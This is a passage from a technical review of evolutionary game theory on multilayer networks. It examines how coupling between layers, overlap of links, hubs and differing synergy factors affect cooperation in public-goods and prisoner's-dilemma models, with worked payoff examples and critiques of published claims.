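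If each success or failure changed influence enough, the population split into high-influence and low-influence classes, with very few players in between. Cooperation was highest when about half the players had links, close to the best fraction in the earlier study. Cooperators then made up about half the population even at b above 1.3. On an isolated lattice they die out at b = 1.0357, and in earlier work with changing influence on a single lattice they did not survive above b = 1.18. Links to random players on the other lattice helped less than links to counterparts, so matching positions contributed to cooperation along with inequality.

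In *Rewarding evolutionary fitness with links between populations promotes cooperation*, Wang, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) studied the prisoner's dilemma and the public-goods game. A player has a link to a counterpart in the other population only while its utility is at least a threshold E. The link adds half of the counterpart's payoff to the player's utility, while the counterpart gains nothing. In both games, cooperation rose as E increased, then dropped abruptly at a critical value. Just below that value, players with links were rare and mostly cooperators, and their neighbours tended to copy them.

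The collapse starts at the edges of clusters. At r = 3.8, a cooperator deep inside a cluster earns 14 from its five groups, while one on a straight edge earns 8.68. If E is too high for cooperators at the edge to reach, defectors can invade there, and the players inside eventually lose their high payoffs. The critical value of E is therefore below the most a cooperator can earn. It is also lower when r is low, because clusters are then smaller.

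A small difference in E can greatly affect cooperation. One prisoner's dilemma simulation, on random networks with eight links per player, started with 780 cooperators in a population of 40,000. With E = 5.9, players with links spread and cooperation rose to a high level. With E = 6.0, almost no one earned a link, and cooperation remained low.

### Coupling without shared payoffs

Lattices can also affect each other when no payoffs cross between them. Szolnoki and Perc (2013), in *Information sharing promotes prosocial behaviour*, made players a tenth as likely as usual to change strategy if their counterpart on the other lattice had the same one. In a second version, the chance of switching depended on how many of the five players in the counterpart's group had the same strategy, and it fell to a tenth only if all five did.

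The rule treats both strategies alike, but in the prisoner's dilemma it helped cooperators much more. Without shared information, cooperators could take over at values of the temptation b up to about 0.95. Information from one counterpart raised this limit to about 1.08, and information from the whole group raised it to about 1.16. Defectors advance quickly into places where their counterparts are still surrounded by cooperators, so they get no support from the other lattice and easily switch back to cooperating. Cooperators advance slowly, and the borders of their clusters move almost in step on both lattices.

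The same rule helped in the public-goods game, but Szolnoki and Perc call the effect "rather modest". The benefit was especially small when players took information from a whole group instead of one counterpart. Shared groups blur the borders between cooperators and defectors, so more defectors find support on the other lattice. Large gains in two-player games are therefore weak evidence for equally large gains in public-goods games.

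Coupling can also reduce cooperation. In *Evolution of cooperation driven by collective interdependence on multilayer networks*, Chen, Yang and Wu (2021) used the public-goods game and linked whole groups instead of single players. With probability p, a group on one lattice and the corresponding group on the other also played a joint game with its own synergy factor. When this factor was small, more joint games meant less cooperation. When it was large, cooperators did best at a nonzero level of coupling and worst at a low level. Chen and colleagues also studied populations without network structure, where joint games helped only if their synergy factor exceeded a threshold.

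The effect of coupling also depends on the kind of network. *Combined effect of incentives and coupling in multigames in two-layer networks* (2025) describes a regular network coupled to a scale-free one, with incentives to contribute. Cooperation was strongest at moderate coupling and fell when coupling was excessive. Coupling helped cooperation on the regular network but not on the scale-free one.

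## When does playing in several layers at once help cooperation?

In the coupled-lattice models, both networks had the same links, and Wang and colleagues left open how much the networks could differ before the benefit disappeared. In 2017, Battiston and colleagues studied a version of this question in which each person plays in every layer. In their simulations, extra layers lowered the survival threshold only when the layers had enough links in common.

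### More layers, with and without shared links

Each simulation had 10,000 players with four randomly assigned neighbours in every layer, and half started as cooperators. Players had a separate strategy for each layer and compared total payoffs, but copied in only one layer at a time. The noise K was 0.5.

| Number of layers | r_c, identical layers | r_c, no shared links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
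| 2 | about 3.25 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 2.35 | 3.75 |

With ten identical layers, cooperators survive when a contributor gets back as little as 47 per cent of each unit, compared with 75 per cent on a single layer. The second layer lowers the threshold by about 0.5 and the next eight together lower it by another 0.9, so later layers add less. Identical layers give players no new neighbours, so the gain must come from players having a separate strategy in each layer and adding up their payoffs across layers.

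An example with r = 3.5 shows how a second layer can protect a cluster. Ana cooperates in both layers, and her neighbour Ben defects in both. In layer one, defectors have spread through the cluster around Ana, and only one of her four neighbours still cooperates. If that neighbour's other neighbours all cooperate, and the defectors around Ana and Ben have no cooperating neighbours besides Ana, then Ana's five groups contain 10 cooperators in total and Ben's contain 3. Ana earns 0.1 less than Ben (7 × 3.5/5 − 5 = −0.1), so he would copy her with a probability of 0.45.

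The cluster is more intact in layer two, where two of Ana's neighbours cooperate. The totals there are 15 and 4, so she leads by 2.7. Her combined lead is 2.6, which raises the probability that Ben copies her cooperation in layer one to 0.99. Damage to a cluster in one layer matters less while the matching cluster in the other layer is intact, much as on the coupled lattices.

If the layers shared no links, Ben's position in layer two would be unrelated to Ana's. Knowing that Ana cooperates in layer one would not help predict whether she earns more or less than Ben in layer two. The second layer would make the comparison less reliable without favouring cooperators. Zhang and colleagues proved something similar for populations divided into groups, where under weak selection one layer's payoffs have a vanishing effect on the strategy in the other. With identical layers, part of the gain may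 also come from lower effective noise, because total payoffs grow with the number of layers while K stays the same.

### How much overlap is enough?

A person's social circles usually overlap in part. Battiston and colleagues therefore varied the overlap ω between two layers from 0 to 1 and recorded the outcome for each combination of ω and r. Everyone defects in both layers at low r, cooperators and defectors coexist at intermediate r, and everyone cooperates in both layers at high r.

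Overlap shifts only the boundary at which cooperators begin to survive, from r = 3.75 without overlap to about 3.25 with full overlap. The benefit shrinks abruptly once the overlap ω drops below about 0.25 and disappears as ω approaches zero.

At an overlap of 0.25, each layer shares 40 per cent of its links with the other, so on average 1.6 of a player's four neighbours are the same in both. This is far below the "near perfect topological overlap" described as a requirement in the 2017 paper's discussion. The largest reductions in r_c do need high overlap, but the phase diagram does not support the claim that a smaller overlap gives no benefit.

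The transition to full cooperation, at r of about 6, does not depend on the overlap. Even while both strategies persist, overlap quickly stops affecting the level of cooperation as r rises above the survival threshold. A second layer can thus sustain some cooperators that would otherwise die out, but it does not help eliminate the last defectors, possibly because these are scattered individuals. Cooperators near their own threshold live in clusters, which can be supported by matching clusters in a second layer.

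Overlap can also matter because it lets players respond in one game to what a partner did in another. Basak and Sengupta (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in multichannel games on multiplex networks*, studied repeated two-player donation games on two layers. Players who met in both layers could respond to a defection in one game by defecting in both. Linking the games promoted cooperation only when the overlap was substantial. Players in the public-goods simulations don't retaliate, so overlap matters there for a different reason.

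### Layers with different synergy factors

Contributions may be more productive in one setting than in another. Battiston and colleagues gave two layers separate synergy factors, r₁ and r₂. When the layers had identical links and both factors were below 3.75, cooperators survived if, approximately,

r₁ + r₂ > 6.5

A factor of 3.0 in one layer therefore requires just over 3.5 in the other, and neither layer could sustain cooperation by itself at those values. When the factors are equal, the condition gives the familiar threshold of 3.25 in each layer.

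The payoffs suggest why the sum matters. Take a cooperator and a neighbouring defector who behave the same way in both layers and have the same surroundings in both. If the cooperator's five groups contain S_C cooperators in total and the defector's contain S_D, the cooperator's combined lead is

(r₁ + r₂)(S_C − S_D)/5 − 10

Raising one factor and lowering the other by the same amount leaves this lead unchanged. Actual players do not always behave the same way in both layers, so the formula explains the shape of the boundary better than its exact position.

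A higher factor in one layer can compensate for a lower factor in the other only up to a limit. If one factor is 2.75, the other has to be 3.75, which is high enough for that layer to sustain cooperators alone. The pairs of factors for which two layers sustain cooperators together, but neither would alone, form a triangle with corners at (2.75, 3.75), (3.75, 3.75) and (3.75, 2.75). This triangle contains about 7 per cent of all pairs of factors between 1 and 3.75.

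Inside the triangle, cooperators must survive in both layers. If everyone defected in layer two, no one would earn anything there, so layer one would behave as an isolated network. Its cooperators would then die out, because r₁ is below 3.75. The same holds with the layers exchanged.

The outcomes for two layers are as follows.

| Synergy factors | Identical layers | No shared links |
|---|---|---|
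| Both below 3.75, sum below about 6.5 | Everyone defects | Everyone defects |
| Both below 3.75, sum above about 6.5 | Cooperators survive in both layers | Everyone defects |
| One between 3.75 and 6, the other below 3.75 | Cooperators survive | Cooperators survive |
| One above 6, the other below 3.75 | Full cooperation in one, full defection in the other | Full cooperation in one, full defection in the other |
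| Both above 6 | Everyone cooperates | Everyone cooperates |

A layer with a very high synergy factor cannot sustain cooperation in a layer with a low one. Once everyone in the first layer cooperates, they all earn the same there, and that income cancels out when players compare totals, as it did on the coupled lattices. A layer can help another only while some of its players earn more than others. In these simulations every player has four links per layer, so incomes within a layer can differ only because of who cooperates.

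### Does one layer have to sustain cooperation alone?

In the 2017 paper, two identical layers with a synergy factor of r = 3.4 in each keep their cooperators, although either layer alone would end in full defection because the single-layer threshold is 3.75. The abstract says that enhanced cooperation requires significant overlap together with "at least one layer being able to sustain some cooperation" through a high enough synergy factor. The natural reading is that at least one layer's factor must exceed 3.75, which this result contradicts.

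In the simulations, overlap determines whether cooperators survive only when both factors are below 3.75. Once one factor exceeds 3.75, cooperators survive somewhere in the system with or without shared links. The condition in the abstract is nearly the reverse of this. The paper's discussion section gives the same condition as the simulations and adds that the average factor across the layers must be high enough.

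The abstract's condition would be true if "able to sustain" meant able to do so with the other layer's help, but it would then be uninformative, because it would mean only that cooperation survives where it survives.

Basak and Sengupta repeat the mistaken version in their summary of the earlier work, where they say that the dominance of cooperators depends on overlap and on a high synergy factor in at least one layer. In their 2026 review, Battiston and colleagues correctly give the condition as an average above 3.25, but they also state that cooperation can survive in all layers even if one of them has an extremely low factor. If neither factor may exceed 3.75, an average of 3.25 means that neither can be below 2.75. At 2.75, a contributor still gets back 55 per cent of each unit contributed.

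For two identical layers with groups of five and K = 0.5, the data thus support the rule that if both factors are below 3.75, their average has to exceed about 3.25. In their discussion section, Battiston and colleagues refer more generally to an average across all layers, but they tested unequal factors only with two layers. With ten layers, they gave every layer the same factor, so it remains open whether one productive layer could make up for nine poor ones.

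### Players who behave differently in different layers

With two layers, coherence is the share of players who make the same choice in both. As r rises from low values, coherence falls from 1 to a minimum and later returns to 1. When the layers were identical, adding more moved this minimum to a lower r, just as it lowered the survival threshold. When the layers shared no links, the minimum stayed at the same r for any number of layers.

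In both cases the minimum coherence also fell as layers were added, but much of that drop would occur even if players chose at random. Players who chose independently at random in each layer and cooperated half the time would have a coherence of 0.50 with two layers and about 0.25 with ten, because they would rarely make the same choice in all ten. Battiston and colleagues make the same point about layers without shared links. Lower coherence in a ten-layer system is therefore not in itself evidence that players specialise in cooperating in particular layers.

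### Identical layers that settle at different levels

Battiston and colleagues found that, in the range where both strategies persist, two layers with the same synergy factor and the same kind of links often end up with different shares of cooperators. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking because the difference arises even though the rules favour neither layer.

With two layers, this difference can never be larger than one minus the coherence. Players who cooperate in both layers, or in neither, contribute equally to the two totals, so the difference is the share of players who cooperate only in layer one minus the share who cooperate only in layer two. If 30 per cent cooperate in both, 30 per cent only in layer one, 10 per cent only in layer two and 30 per cent in neither, then layer one has 60 per cent cooperators, layer two has 40 per cent, and coherence is 0.6.

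In *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Interdependent Networked Game*, Jin and Wang (2012) found the previously mentioned split between strongly coupled networks in the prisoner's dilemma. In their 2015 survey, Wang and colleagues attribute it to matched players with different strategies. The split occurs when one kind of mixed pair, such as a cooperator on the upper network matched with a defector on the lower, spreads more than the reverse pair.

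Some differences between layers are built into the model rather than spontaneous. In the 2012 lattice model with a shared utility, cooperation was higher on one lattice because the rule gave the other lattice's payoffs more weight. The 2026 review nevertheless calls this difference spontaneous too.

In the 2017 simulations, the gap between layers grew as overlap fell. It was largest with no shared links at r = 5, where a contributor gets back exactly what it puts in. *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (2020), a review of group interactions, states that the benefits of having several layers disappear completely when overlap goes to zero. That fits the survival threshold, since layers without shared links don't help each other's cooperators survive. But the layers are still not independent, because two large isolated layers with the same r would be expected to settle at nearly the same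 level of cooperation.

The effect may be smaller than it looks, because Battiston and colleagues measured the absolute difference between the layers, which chance alone makes positive. Running the same simulations with two uncoupled layers would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

### Gains without overlap in two-player games

Not every model with separate strategies and summed payoffs requires overlap between layers for cooperation to benefit. The 2026 review describes an early study by Gómez-Gardeñes and co-workers of the prisoner's dilemma on layers whose links were drawn independently at random. Cooperators survived at much higher temptations to defect than on one layer, and adding more layers helped them further. The review contrasts this with merging the layers, which would make the network denser and bring it closer to random mixing, where cooperation dies out.

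*Strategical incoherence regulates cooperation in social dilemmas on multiplex networks* (Matamalas, Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues, 2015) extended the study to other two-player games. It used 1,000 players and 3,000 random links per layer. Two such layers would share only about 0.3 per cent of their links, far below the overlap at which the public-goods simulations show a clear benefit. Yet adding layers raised average cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and in the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator.

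Extra layers also protected defectors. In the snowdrift game, average cooperation fell from 0.734 with one layer to 0.661 with ten. The 2026 review reports that several layers promote cooperation in this game too, which does not match those averages. In the harmony game, where cooperating earns more whatever the other player does, cooperation was always complete with one layer but averaged 0.932 with five and 0.910 with ten.

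Matamalas and colleagues explain how defection can last in such a favourable game. Suppose that a cooperator earns 1 from another cooperator and 0.5 from a defector, and that a defector earns 0.5 from a cooperator. One player defects in layer one, where it has four links, and cooperates in four other layers, where it has 30 links in total. Everyone else cooperates in every layer. The defector earns 2 in layer one and 30 in the others, for a total of 32. A neighbour with six links in every layer earns 5.5 in layer one and 24 in the others, for a total of 29.5. The neighbour may copy the defection in layer one because the defector's total is higher, even though the neighbour earned much more in that layer.

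This depends on players having different numbers of links. If the defector and the neighbour both had six links in each layer, they would earn the same in the four cooperative layers, and the defector would earn less overall because it gets 3 in layer one while the neighbour gets 5.5. The 2017 public-goods simulations removed this inequality by giving everyone four links per layer. They also used groups instead of pairs, and a copying rule under which players sometimes imitate a worse-off neighbour, which cannot happen under the rule of Matamalas and colleagues. Any of these differences could explain why unrelated layers helped cooperators in one set of simulations and not in the other, but unequal numbers of links are a strong candidate, given the calculation for the harmony game.

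## What changes when some players have far more links than others?

On a single network, a hub gains when its neighbours copy its cooperation and loses when they copy its defection. Several layers can weaken this feedback, since a hub that loses most of its income in one layer by defecting may still earn enough in the others that its neighbours keep copying it. The size of this effect depends on whether the same players are hubs in every layer and on what passes between layers. Most of the evidence comes from two-player games.

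### Random layers in the prisoner's dilemma

Gómez-Gardeñes, Reinares and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Multiplex Networks*, drew the links of each layer independently at random (Erdős–Rényi networks), so players differed moderately in how many links they had. Most runs had 250 players, each with an average of 3 or 20 links per layer, and up to 20 layers. They used the same prisoner's dilemma as the coupled-lattice studies, in which b is what a defector earns against a cooperator.

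Players had a separate strategy for each layer and compared total payoffs. They copied only neighbours who had earned more. The probability of copying was the payoff difference divided by the product of b and the larger of the two players' total link counts.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have three links in every layer and b is 1.5. In layer one, Ben defects against two cooperators and earns 3, while Ana cooperates with one other cooperator and earns 1. If this were the only layer, she would copy him with probability 2/(1.5 × 3) = 0.44. With ten layers, if they earn the same in the other nine, the probability falls to 0.04. If Ana earns 3 more than Ben across the other nine layers, she is ahead overall, and Ben may copy her cooperation instead.

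Extra layers made cooperation less sensitive to b. As the number of layers rose, cooperation fell at low b but increased at high b. With many layers, some cooperators survived at b above 3, where a single scale-free network fails to sustain them.

Cooperation was this resilient only when players could use a different strategy in each layer. When they had to use one strategy everywhere, extra layers made cooperation collapse at lower values of b. The resilience also depended on clusters, because defection took over when everyone in a layer was linked to everyone else.

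In another test, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues replaced each player's income from the other layers with a new random amount each round. This only weakly reproduced the effect of extra layers, and they conclude that the way cooperation becomes distributed across layers is essential. But they generated the random amounts as if everyone had three links in each of the other layers, so no player could consistently earn more by having more links. The test therefore can't separate the effect of how strategies are arranged from the effect of lasting differences in income.

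The paper contains no public-goods game, although work on such games often cites it. Its results need not carry over, because a cooperator surrounded by defectors loses nothing in this version of the prisoner's dilemma, however many links it has. In a public-goods game with a fixed cost per game, extra links add to that cooperator's losses. With ten links, it contributes 11 units, one to each of its groups. If each group has 11 members and no other cooperators, it gets back r in total, so at r = 5 it loses 6.

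### Defectors who live on income from other layers

Unequal numbers of links can also protect defectors, as they did in the harmony-game simulations of Matamalas and colleagues. The researchers also calculated how likely a lone defector in one layer is to survive if it cooperates in every other layer. It survives if none of its neighbours in that layer earns more in total. As the number of layers grows, the game's payoffs affect this probability less, because that layer contributes a smaller share of total income.

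A defector is less likely to survive in a denser network, because a single richer neighbour is enough to undermine it. If each neighbour independently had an even chance of being poorer, a defector with three neighbours would have a 1/8 chance of being safe, and one with 20 neighbours would have a chance of about one in a million.

Simulations with many layers can take a long time to settle. In those by Matamalas and colleagues, a single layer needed 10,000 to 20,000 steps, while ten layers needed at least ten times as many in an extreme case. Near the boundary between mostly cooperative and mostly defecting populations, cooperation was sometimes still rising by about 0.1 per cent every 1,000 steps when they measured it, so some of their multilayer averages may be slightly too low.

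In both studies, links in each layer were independent of those in the others, so a player with many links in one layer usually had an ordinary number in the next. Adding layers therefore makes players' total incomes more equal. With an average of three links per layer, the typical spread in players' numbers of links is 58 per cent of the average for one layer and 18 per cent for ten layers combined. If the same players had the most links in every layer, the spread would stay at 58 per cent.

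### When the same players are hubs everywhere

Kleineberg (2017), in *Evolutionary games on scale-free multiplex networks*, studied networks where the same players are hubs in several layers. In most of the two-player games tested, the hubs' starting strategies largely decided the outcome, and changing the payoffs made little difference. Kleineberg called this topological enslavement and later published a fuller study of it with Dirk Helbing.

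The simulations used scale-free layers with 2,000 or 5,000 players, half of whom started as cooperators in each layer. One parameter controlled how closely players' numbers of links matched across layers. Players had a separate strategy in each layer and copied strategies under the Fermi rule, with noise K = 0.5, by comparing payoffs averaged over all layers. Averaging keeps payoff differences from growing relative to the noise as layers are added.

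Kleineberg illustrates the mechanism with a hub whose neighbours have no other links. Suppose the hub has 20 such neighbours in each of two layers, and half of them cooperate in each layer. The hub starts as a cooperator in layer one and a defector in layer two. Two cooperators who play each other earn 1 each, two defectors earn nothing, and the other payoffs depend on the game.

| | Harmony game | Prisoner's dilemma |
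|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's payoff against a defector | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Defector's payoff against a cooperator | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Hub's income in layer one, where it cooperates | 15 | 5 |
| Hub's income in layer two, where it defects | 5 | 15 |
| Hub's total | 20 | 20 |

In both games the hub averages 10 per layer, while its neighbours average at most 0.75. The neighbours therefore copy the hub almost every time, so layer one becomes fully cooperative and layer two fills with defectors. The hub then earns 20 in layer one and nothing in layer two, so its total is still 20.

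In the harmony game, for example, a hub's income from layer one breaks the usual feedback against defecting in layer two. If layer two existed alone, the hub would earn less from defecting as its neighbours copied it. Once only one neighbour still cooperated, the hub and that neighbour would earn 0.5 each, and if the hub compared itself with that neighbour, it would copy it with a probability of one half. With the income from layer one included, the probability is less than one in a hundred million.

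In the simulations, enslavement was moderate with two layers and became dominant with about five or more. One likely reason is that a hub needs at least one layer where its followers cooperate. If hubs are equally likely to start as cooperators or defectors in each layer, a quarter of them defect in both layers when there are two, but only one in 32 defects in every layer when there are five.

With many layers and the same hubs in each, about half of all choices were cooperative in the harmony game, the stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. Enslavement therefore raised cooperation where defectors would otherwise have prevailed and lowered it where cooperators would have. The final level matches the starting level of one half, as expected if neighbours adopt the hubs' initial choices. A stronger test of this explanation would be to start with, say, 80 per cent cooperators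 and check whether the final level also rises.

### Would hubs also dominate a public-goods game?

We can work out the same example for a public-goods game with a fixed cost per game. The hub's own group has 21 members in each layer, and each neighbour's group contains only that neighbour and the hub. At r = 1.6, the hub earns 3.84 in layer one, where it cooperates, and 8.76 in layer two, where it defects. Its total of 12.6 is far above the 2.4 earned by the richest neighbours, who defect in both layers.

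Once the neighbours have copied the hub in both layers, the hub earns 0.6 in each of its 21 groups in layer one and nothing in layer two, again a total of 12.6. Full cooperation in one layer can thus support full defection in the other.

But the hub leads only because players add up their payoffs across groups. If players average the payoffs from their groups within each layer, as in Wang and Su's calculations for single networks, the hub's total falls to 0.6 and its richest neighbours' totals fall to 1.2. The neighbours would then be less likely to copy the hub than to keep their own strategies. Enslavement in public-goods games should therefore depend on how a model combines payoffs, even when the links and the synergy factor are the same.

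### When players carry strategies between layers

Kleineberg also tested a second kind of coupling, in which payoffs stay within their own layer but strategies pass between layers. Players usually copied neighbours based on payoffs in a single layer. With a probability of 0.2 per round, they instead copied their own strategy from one layer to another, as someone who prefers to behave consistently at home and at work might.

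The layers came from a model that places players on a hidden map and tends to link those close to each other, which creates many triangles. When players' positions and numbers of links in one layer were unrelated to those in the other, the outcome resembled that of an unstructured population, and the benefit of hubs disappeared. When both matched, cooperators survived in clusters that occupied the same parts of the map in both layers. In one stag-hunt run, such clusters lasted for more than 200,000 generations.

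Matching clusters thus matter here for much the same reason as on coupled lattices. A player inside a cooperative cluster in one layer brings cooperation into a cluster in the other layer, rather than a neighbourhood full of defectors. Even with matching layers, cooperation in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma fell quickly as the number of layers grew, though more slowly than with unrelated layers.

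### Copying people one does not play with

Players who copy a hub can affect its payoffs only if they also play with it. *Degree mixing in multilayer networks impedes the evolution of cooperation* (Wang, Wang and Perc, 2014) studied a model in which they might not. Each player had one strategy, earned payoffs from neighbours in one scale-free layer and chose whom to copy from among neighbours in another.

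The researchers varied degree mixing, the tendency of players to link to others with similar or different numbers of links. Hubs link mostly to other hubs in an assortative layer and to players with few links in a disassortative one. The researchers set the strength of this tendency in each layer with a coefficient from −0.3 to 0.3, the range of most real networks. They tested 6,561 combinations of payoffs in two-player games, and each run had at least 10,000 players, an average of four links per player and noise K = 0.1.

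Cooperation generally did best when neither layer had degree mixing. The exception was strong disassortative mixing in both layers, which let cooperators survive at slightly harsher payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. Layers with the same assortativity coefficient were identical, so this exception is effectively a result for a single network. Whenever the coefficients differed, cooperation did worse.

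Cooperation suffered when one layer was assortative and the other disassortative. If the playing layer was assortative and the copying layer disassortative, cooperating hubs could earn well from each other, but the copying layer linked them directly to defectors with few links. With the layers reversed, hubs could copy each other but did not earn enough from their playing partners to support cooperation. In one snowdrift game, cooperators formed one or two giant clusters per network when there was no degree mixing. With mixing, the clusters became smaller and more numerous, especially when the layers differed.

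Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to degree mixing and to the difference between the layers, but their design does not separate the two. Giving the layers different coefficients also changes which players are neighbours in both. Some of the damage could therefore come from lower overlap, which would weaken the connection between a hub's income and its followers' choices even without degree mixing. Testing a pair of layers with no degree mixing but different links would show how much of the damage comes from lower overlap alone.

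A mismatch between the range over which players interact and the range over which they copy can increase cooperation. It did so in some of the simulations in *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks through asymmetry between interaction and replacement* (Inaba and Akiyama, 2023).

### Results by kind of network

*Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2021) compared public-goods games on one layer and on two, using small-world and scale-free networks, and found that two layers promoted cooperation. Its model also changed how players learn by taking their individual preferences into account.

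Links can also form during the game. In *Complex Cooperative Networks from Evolutionary Preferential Attachment*, Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2008) studied a single network where newcomers tended to link to players who did well in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperators ended up mostly on players with a middling number of links, whereas on fixed scale-free networks they tend to occupy the hubs.

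The table combines these results with those for networks where everyone has the same number of links. "Total" means that players compare payoffs summed over layers, and "average" means that they compare the mean payoff per layer.

| Network | Game | Coupling | Measure | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice, two layers | Public goods | Payoffs of neighbours and of partner's neighbours | r_c | Falls from 3.74 to 1.65 as both weights rise to 0.45 | Wang, Szolnoki and Perc, 2013 |
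| Random regular | Public goods | Total, separate strategies | r_c | 3.75 with one layer; 2.35 with ten identical layers; 3.75 with no shared links | Battiston, Perc and Latora |
| Erdős–Rényi | Prisoner's dilemma | Total, separate strategies | Share of cooperative choices | More layers lower it at low b and raise it at high b | Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues |
| Erdős–Rényi | Harmony game | Total, separate strategies | Share of cooperative choices | Falls from 1 to 0.910 with ten layers | Matamalas and colleagues |
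| Scale-free, one layer | Public goods, one cost per player | None | r_c | About 1.5 for an average group of five | Santos, Santos and Pacheco |
| Scale-free, same hubs in each layer | Four two-player games | Average, separate strategies | Share of cooperative choices | About 0.5 with many layers | Kleineberg |
| Scale-free, two layers | Two-player games | Play in one layer, copy in the other | Share of cooperators | Generally lower when the layers differ in degree mixing | Wang and colleagues |
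| Small-world and scale-free, two layers | Public goods | Double-layer group game with a modified learning rule | Level of cooperation | Higher than with one layer | *Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* |
| Growing, one layer | Prisoner's dilemma | None; success attracts new links | Position of cooperators | Mostly on players with a middling number of links | Poncela and colleagues |

None of these studies measured how directly varying overlap affects the survival threshold in a public-goods game when players have unequal numbers of links. Kleineberg and Helbing came closest with a public-goods game on scale-free layers at r = 1.6, but overlap changed only indirectly, through how closely players' positions on the hidden map matched across layers.

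The effects of overlap and shared hubs are hard to separate because shared hubs create some of the overlap. If a hub has links to a fifth of the population in each of two layers, about a fifth of its neighbours in one layer will also be its neighbours in the other by chance, while a player with four links per layer in a population of 10,000 will have almost no neighbours in common. If cooperation rises when the same players are hubs in both layers, the cause could be their high incomes or the links the layers now share.

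Researchers could start with two identical scale-free layers and swap the ends of links in one of them, which lowers the overlap without changing how many links each player has. They could then reassign players to different positions in that layer, so that different players become the hubs, and compare runs with similar overlap. Repeating the runs with a cost per player instead of per game, and with averaged instead of summed payoffs, would show whether hubs matter because of their position or because they take part in more games.

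On random regular layers, cooperators gained nothing without shared links. A smaller experiment could help explain why by running the same public-goods game on independent Erdős–Rényi layers, which would change only how many links each player has. If extra layers then lowered the survival threshold, unequal numbers of links would explain at least part of the difference from the prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise, the group game itself or the copying rule would be the more likely explanation.

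## What can be proved about coupled layers?

Most results on multilayer networks come from simulations. Su and colleagues proved a condition for cooperation in donation games on any two networks, with any starting arrangement, provided that payoffs affect copying only slightly. They conclude that coupling layers tends to promote cooperation. Their proof is sound, but that conclusion depends on where the first cooperators are and on whether the benefits in the second layer can be chosen to suit them.

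### A condition for two layers

Each player has a separate strategy in each layer. In layer one, a cooperator pays a cost c, and every player receives b1 times the share of its neighbours who cooperate. Layer two works the same way with a benefit of b2. At each step, one random player in each layer copies a neighbour's strategy in that layer. Copying follows the death-birth rule, so neighbours with higher total payoffs from the two layers are more likely to be copied.

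Suppose that Ana is about to copy a neighbour in layer one and that one of her neighbours, Ben, cooperates there. Ben competes with Ana's other neighbours, who are two steps away from him. Selection favours cooperation in layer one if a cooperating neighbour such as Ben earns more on average than a neighbour of Ana picked at random:

θ1·b1 + φ01·b2 − θ0·c − φ00·c > θ3·b1 + φ21·b2 − θ2·c − φ20·c

| | Cooperating neighbour | Random neighbour |
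|---|---|---|
| Benefit received in layer one | θ1·b1 | θ3·b1 |
| Benefit received in layer two | φ01·b2 | φ21·b2 |
| Cost paid in layer one | θ0·c | θ2·c |
| Cost paid in layer two | φ00·c | φ20·c |

The subscript of θ counts random steps in layer one. θ1 measures how often two neighbours both cooperate there, and θ3 does the same for players three steps apart. Ben's benefits come from players one step away. His competitor is two steps away, so the competitor's benefits come from players three steps from Ben.

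The φ terms link the layers by measuring how often one player cooperates in layer one while another cooperates in layer two. The first subscript is the number of steps taken in layer one, and the second is the number then taken in layer two. φ00 is high if the same people cooperate in both layers, and φ01 is high if cooperators in layer one have cooperative neighbours in layer two.

All eight values come from copying that ignores payoffs, as in the single-network theory of Wang and Su. Su and colleagues describe them as probabilities, but many are negative, because the calculation sets θ0 and φ00 to zero and measures the others relative to them. This does no harm, since only differences matter. The condition then becomes

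(θ1 − θ3)·b1 + θ2·c + [(φ01 − φ21)·b2 + φ20·c] > 0

The part in square brackets is everything that layer two contributes. Without it, the condition is the one for a single network.

### Ten players on a ring

Su and colleagues illustrate the condition with ten players arranged in the same ring in both layers, each with two neighbours. Each layer starts with one cooperator. For a single ring, θ1 is −4.5, θ2 is −4 and θ3 is −6, so selection favours cooperation when 1.5·b1 exceeds 4c, or when b1/c exceeds 8/3 (about 2.67).

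Now suppose that the cooperator in layer two is next to the cooperator in layer one. The formulas give φ01 = 0.064, φ21 = −0.089 and φ20 = −0.150, and the condition becomes

1.5·b1 + 0.1533·b2 > 4.150·c

At b2/c = 10, the required b1/c falls to 1.74.

The payoffs in the first round show where this help comes from. Suppose the players are numbered 1 to 10 around the ring, player 1 cooperates in layer one, player 2 cooperates in layer two, and c equals 1. Player 1's cooperation can spread to player 2, in competition with player 3, or to player 10, in competition with player 9. In layer one alone, player 1's payoff is one unit below those of both competitors. In layer two, players 1 and 3 each receive 5 from player 2. With both layers combined, player 1 is still one unit behind player 3 but four units ahead of player 9.

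Coupling changes the outcome less than the fall in the threshold suggests. In simulations, it raised the chance that cooperation takes over layer one by about 3 per cent at δ = 0.02 and by up to 28 per cent at δ = 0.2. A lone cooperator on this ring would take over by chance alone in one run out of ten, so defection still wins most of the time even with coupling.

Setting b2/c to 10 is also generous, because selection would then favour cooperation in layer two even without coupling. If both layers have the same ratio of benefit to cost, coupling lowers the threshold only from 2.67 to 2.51. Between those values, selection favours cooperation in both layers when they are coupled but in neither when they are separate. Su and colleagues rightly call attention to this range, but it is narrow on the ring.

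The copying rule matters too. Under the Fermi rule, which most of the public-goods simulations use, a single ring never favours cooperation in the donation game. With the same two starting positions, the formulas of Su and colleagues give a requirement for layer one of roughly

b2/c > 21.5 + 2.4·b1/c

A higher b1 makes this requirement harder to satisfy, because a lone cooperator's benefits go to the neighbours it competes with. The requirement for layer two is the same with b1 and b2 exchanged. No pair of positive benefits satisfies both requirements, so on this ring the Fermi rule can favour cooperation in either layer but not both.

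### Stars and wheels

On a star, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation in a one-layer donation game. Three random steps from a leaf end at the hub, and three from the hub end at a random leaf, just as one step would. θ1 therefore equals θ3, and b1 has no effect. In terms of payoffs, the leaves that compete to replace the hub's strategy all receive the same benefit from the hub.

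A second star can change this. In the example of Su and colleagues, the hub of each layer is a leaf in the other layer and starts as the only cooperator there. Selection favours cooperation in both layers when b1/c and b2/c both exceed

(18N⁴ − 55N³ + 64N² − 33N + 6) / (4N³ − 2N²)

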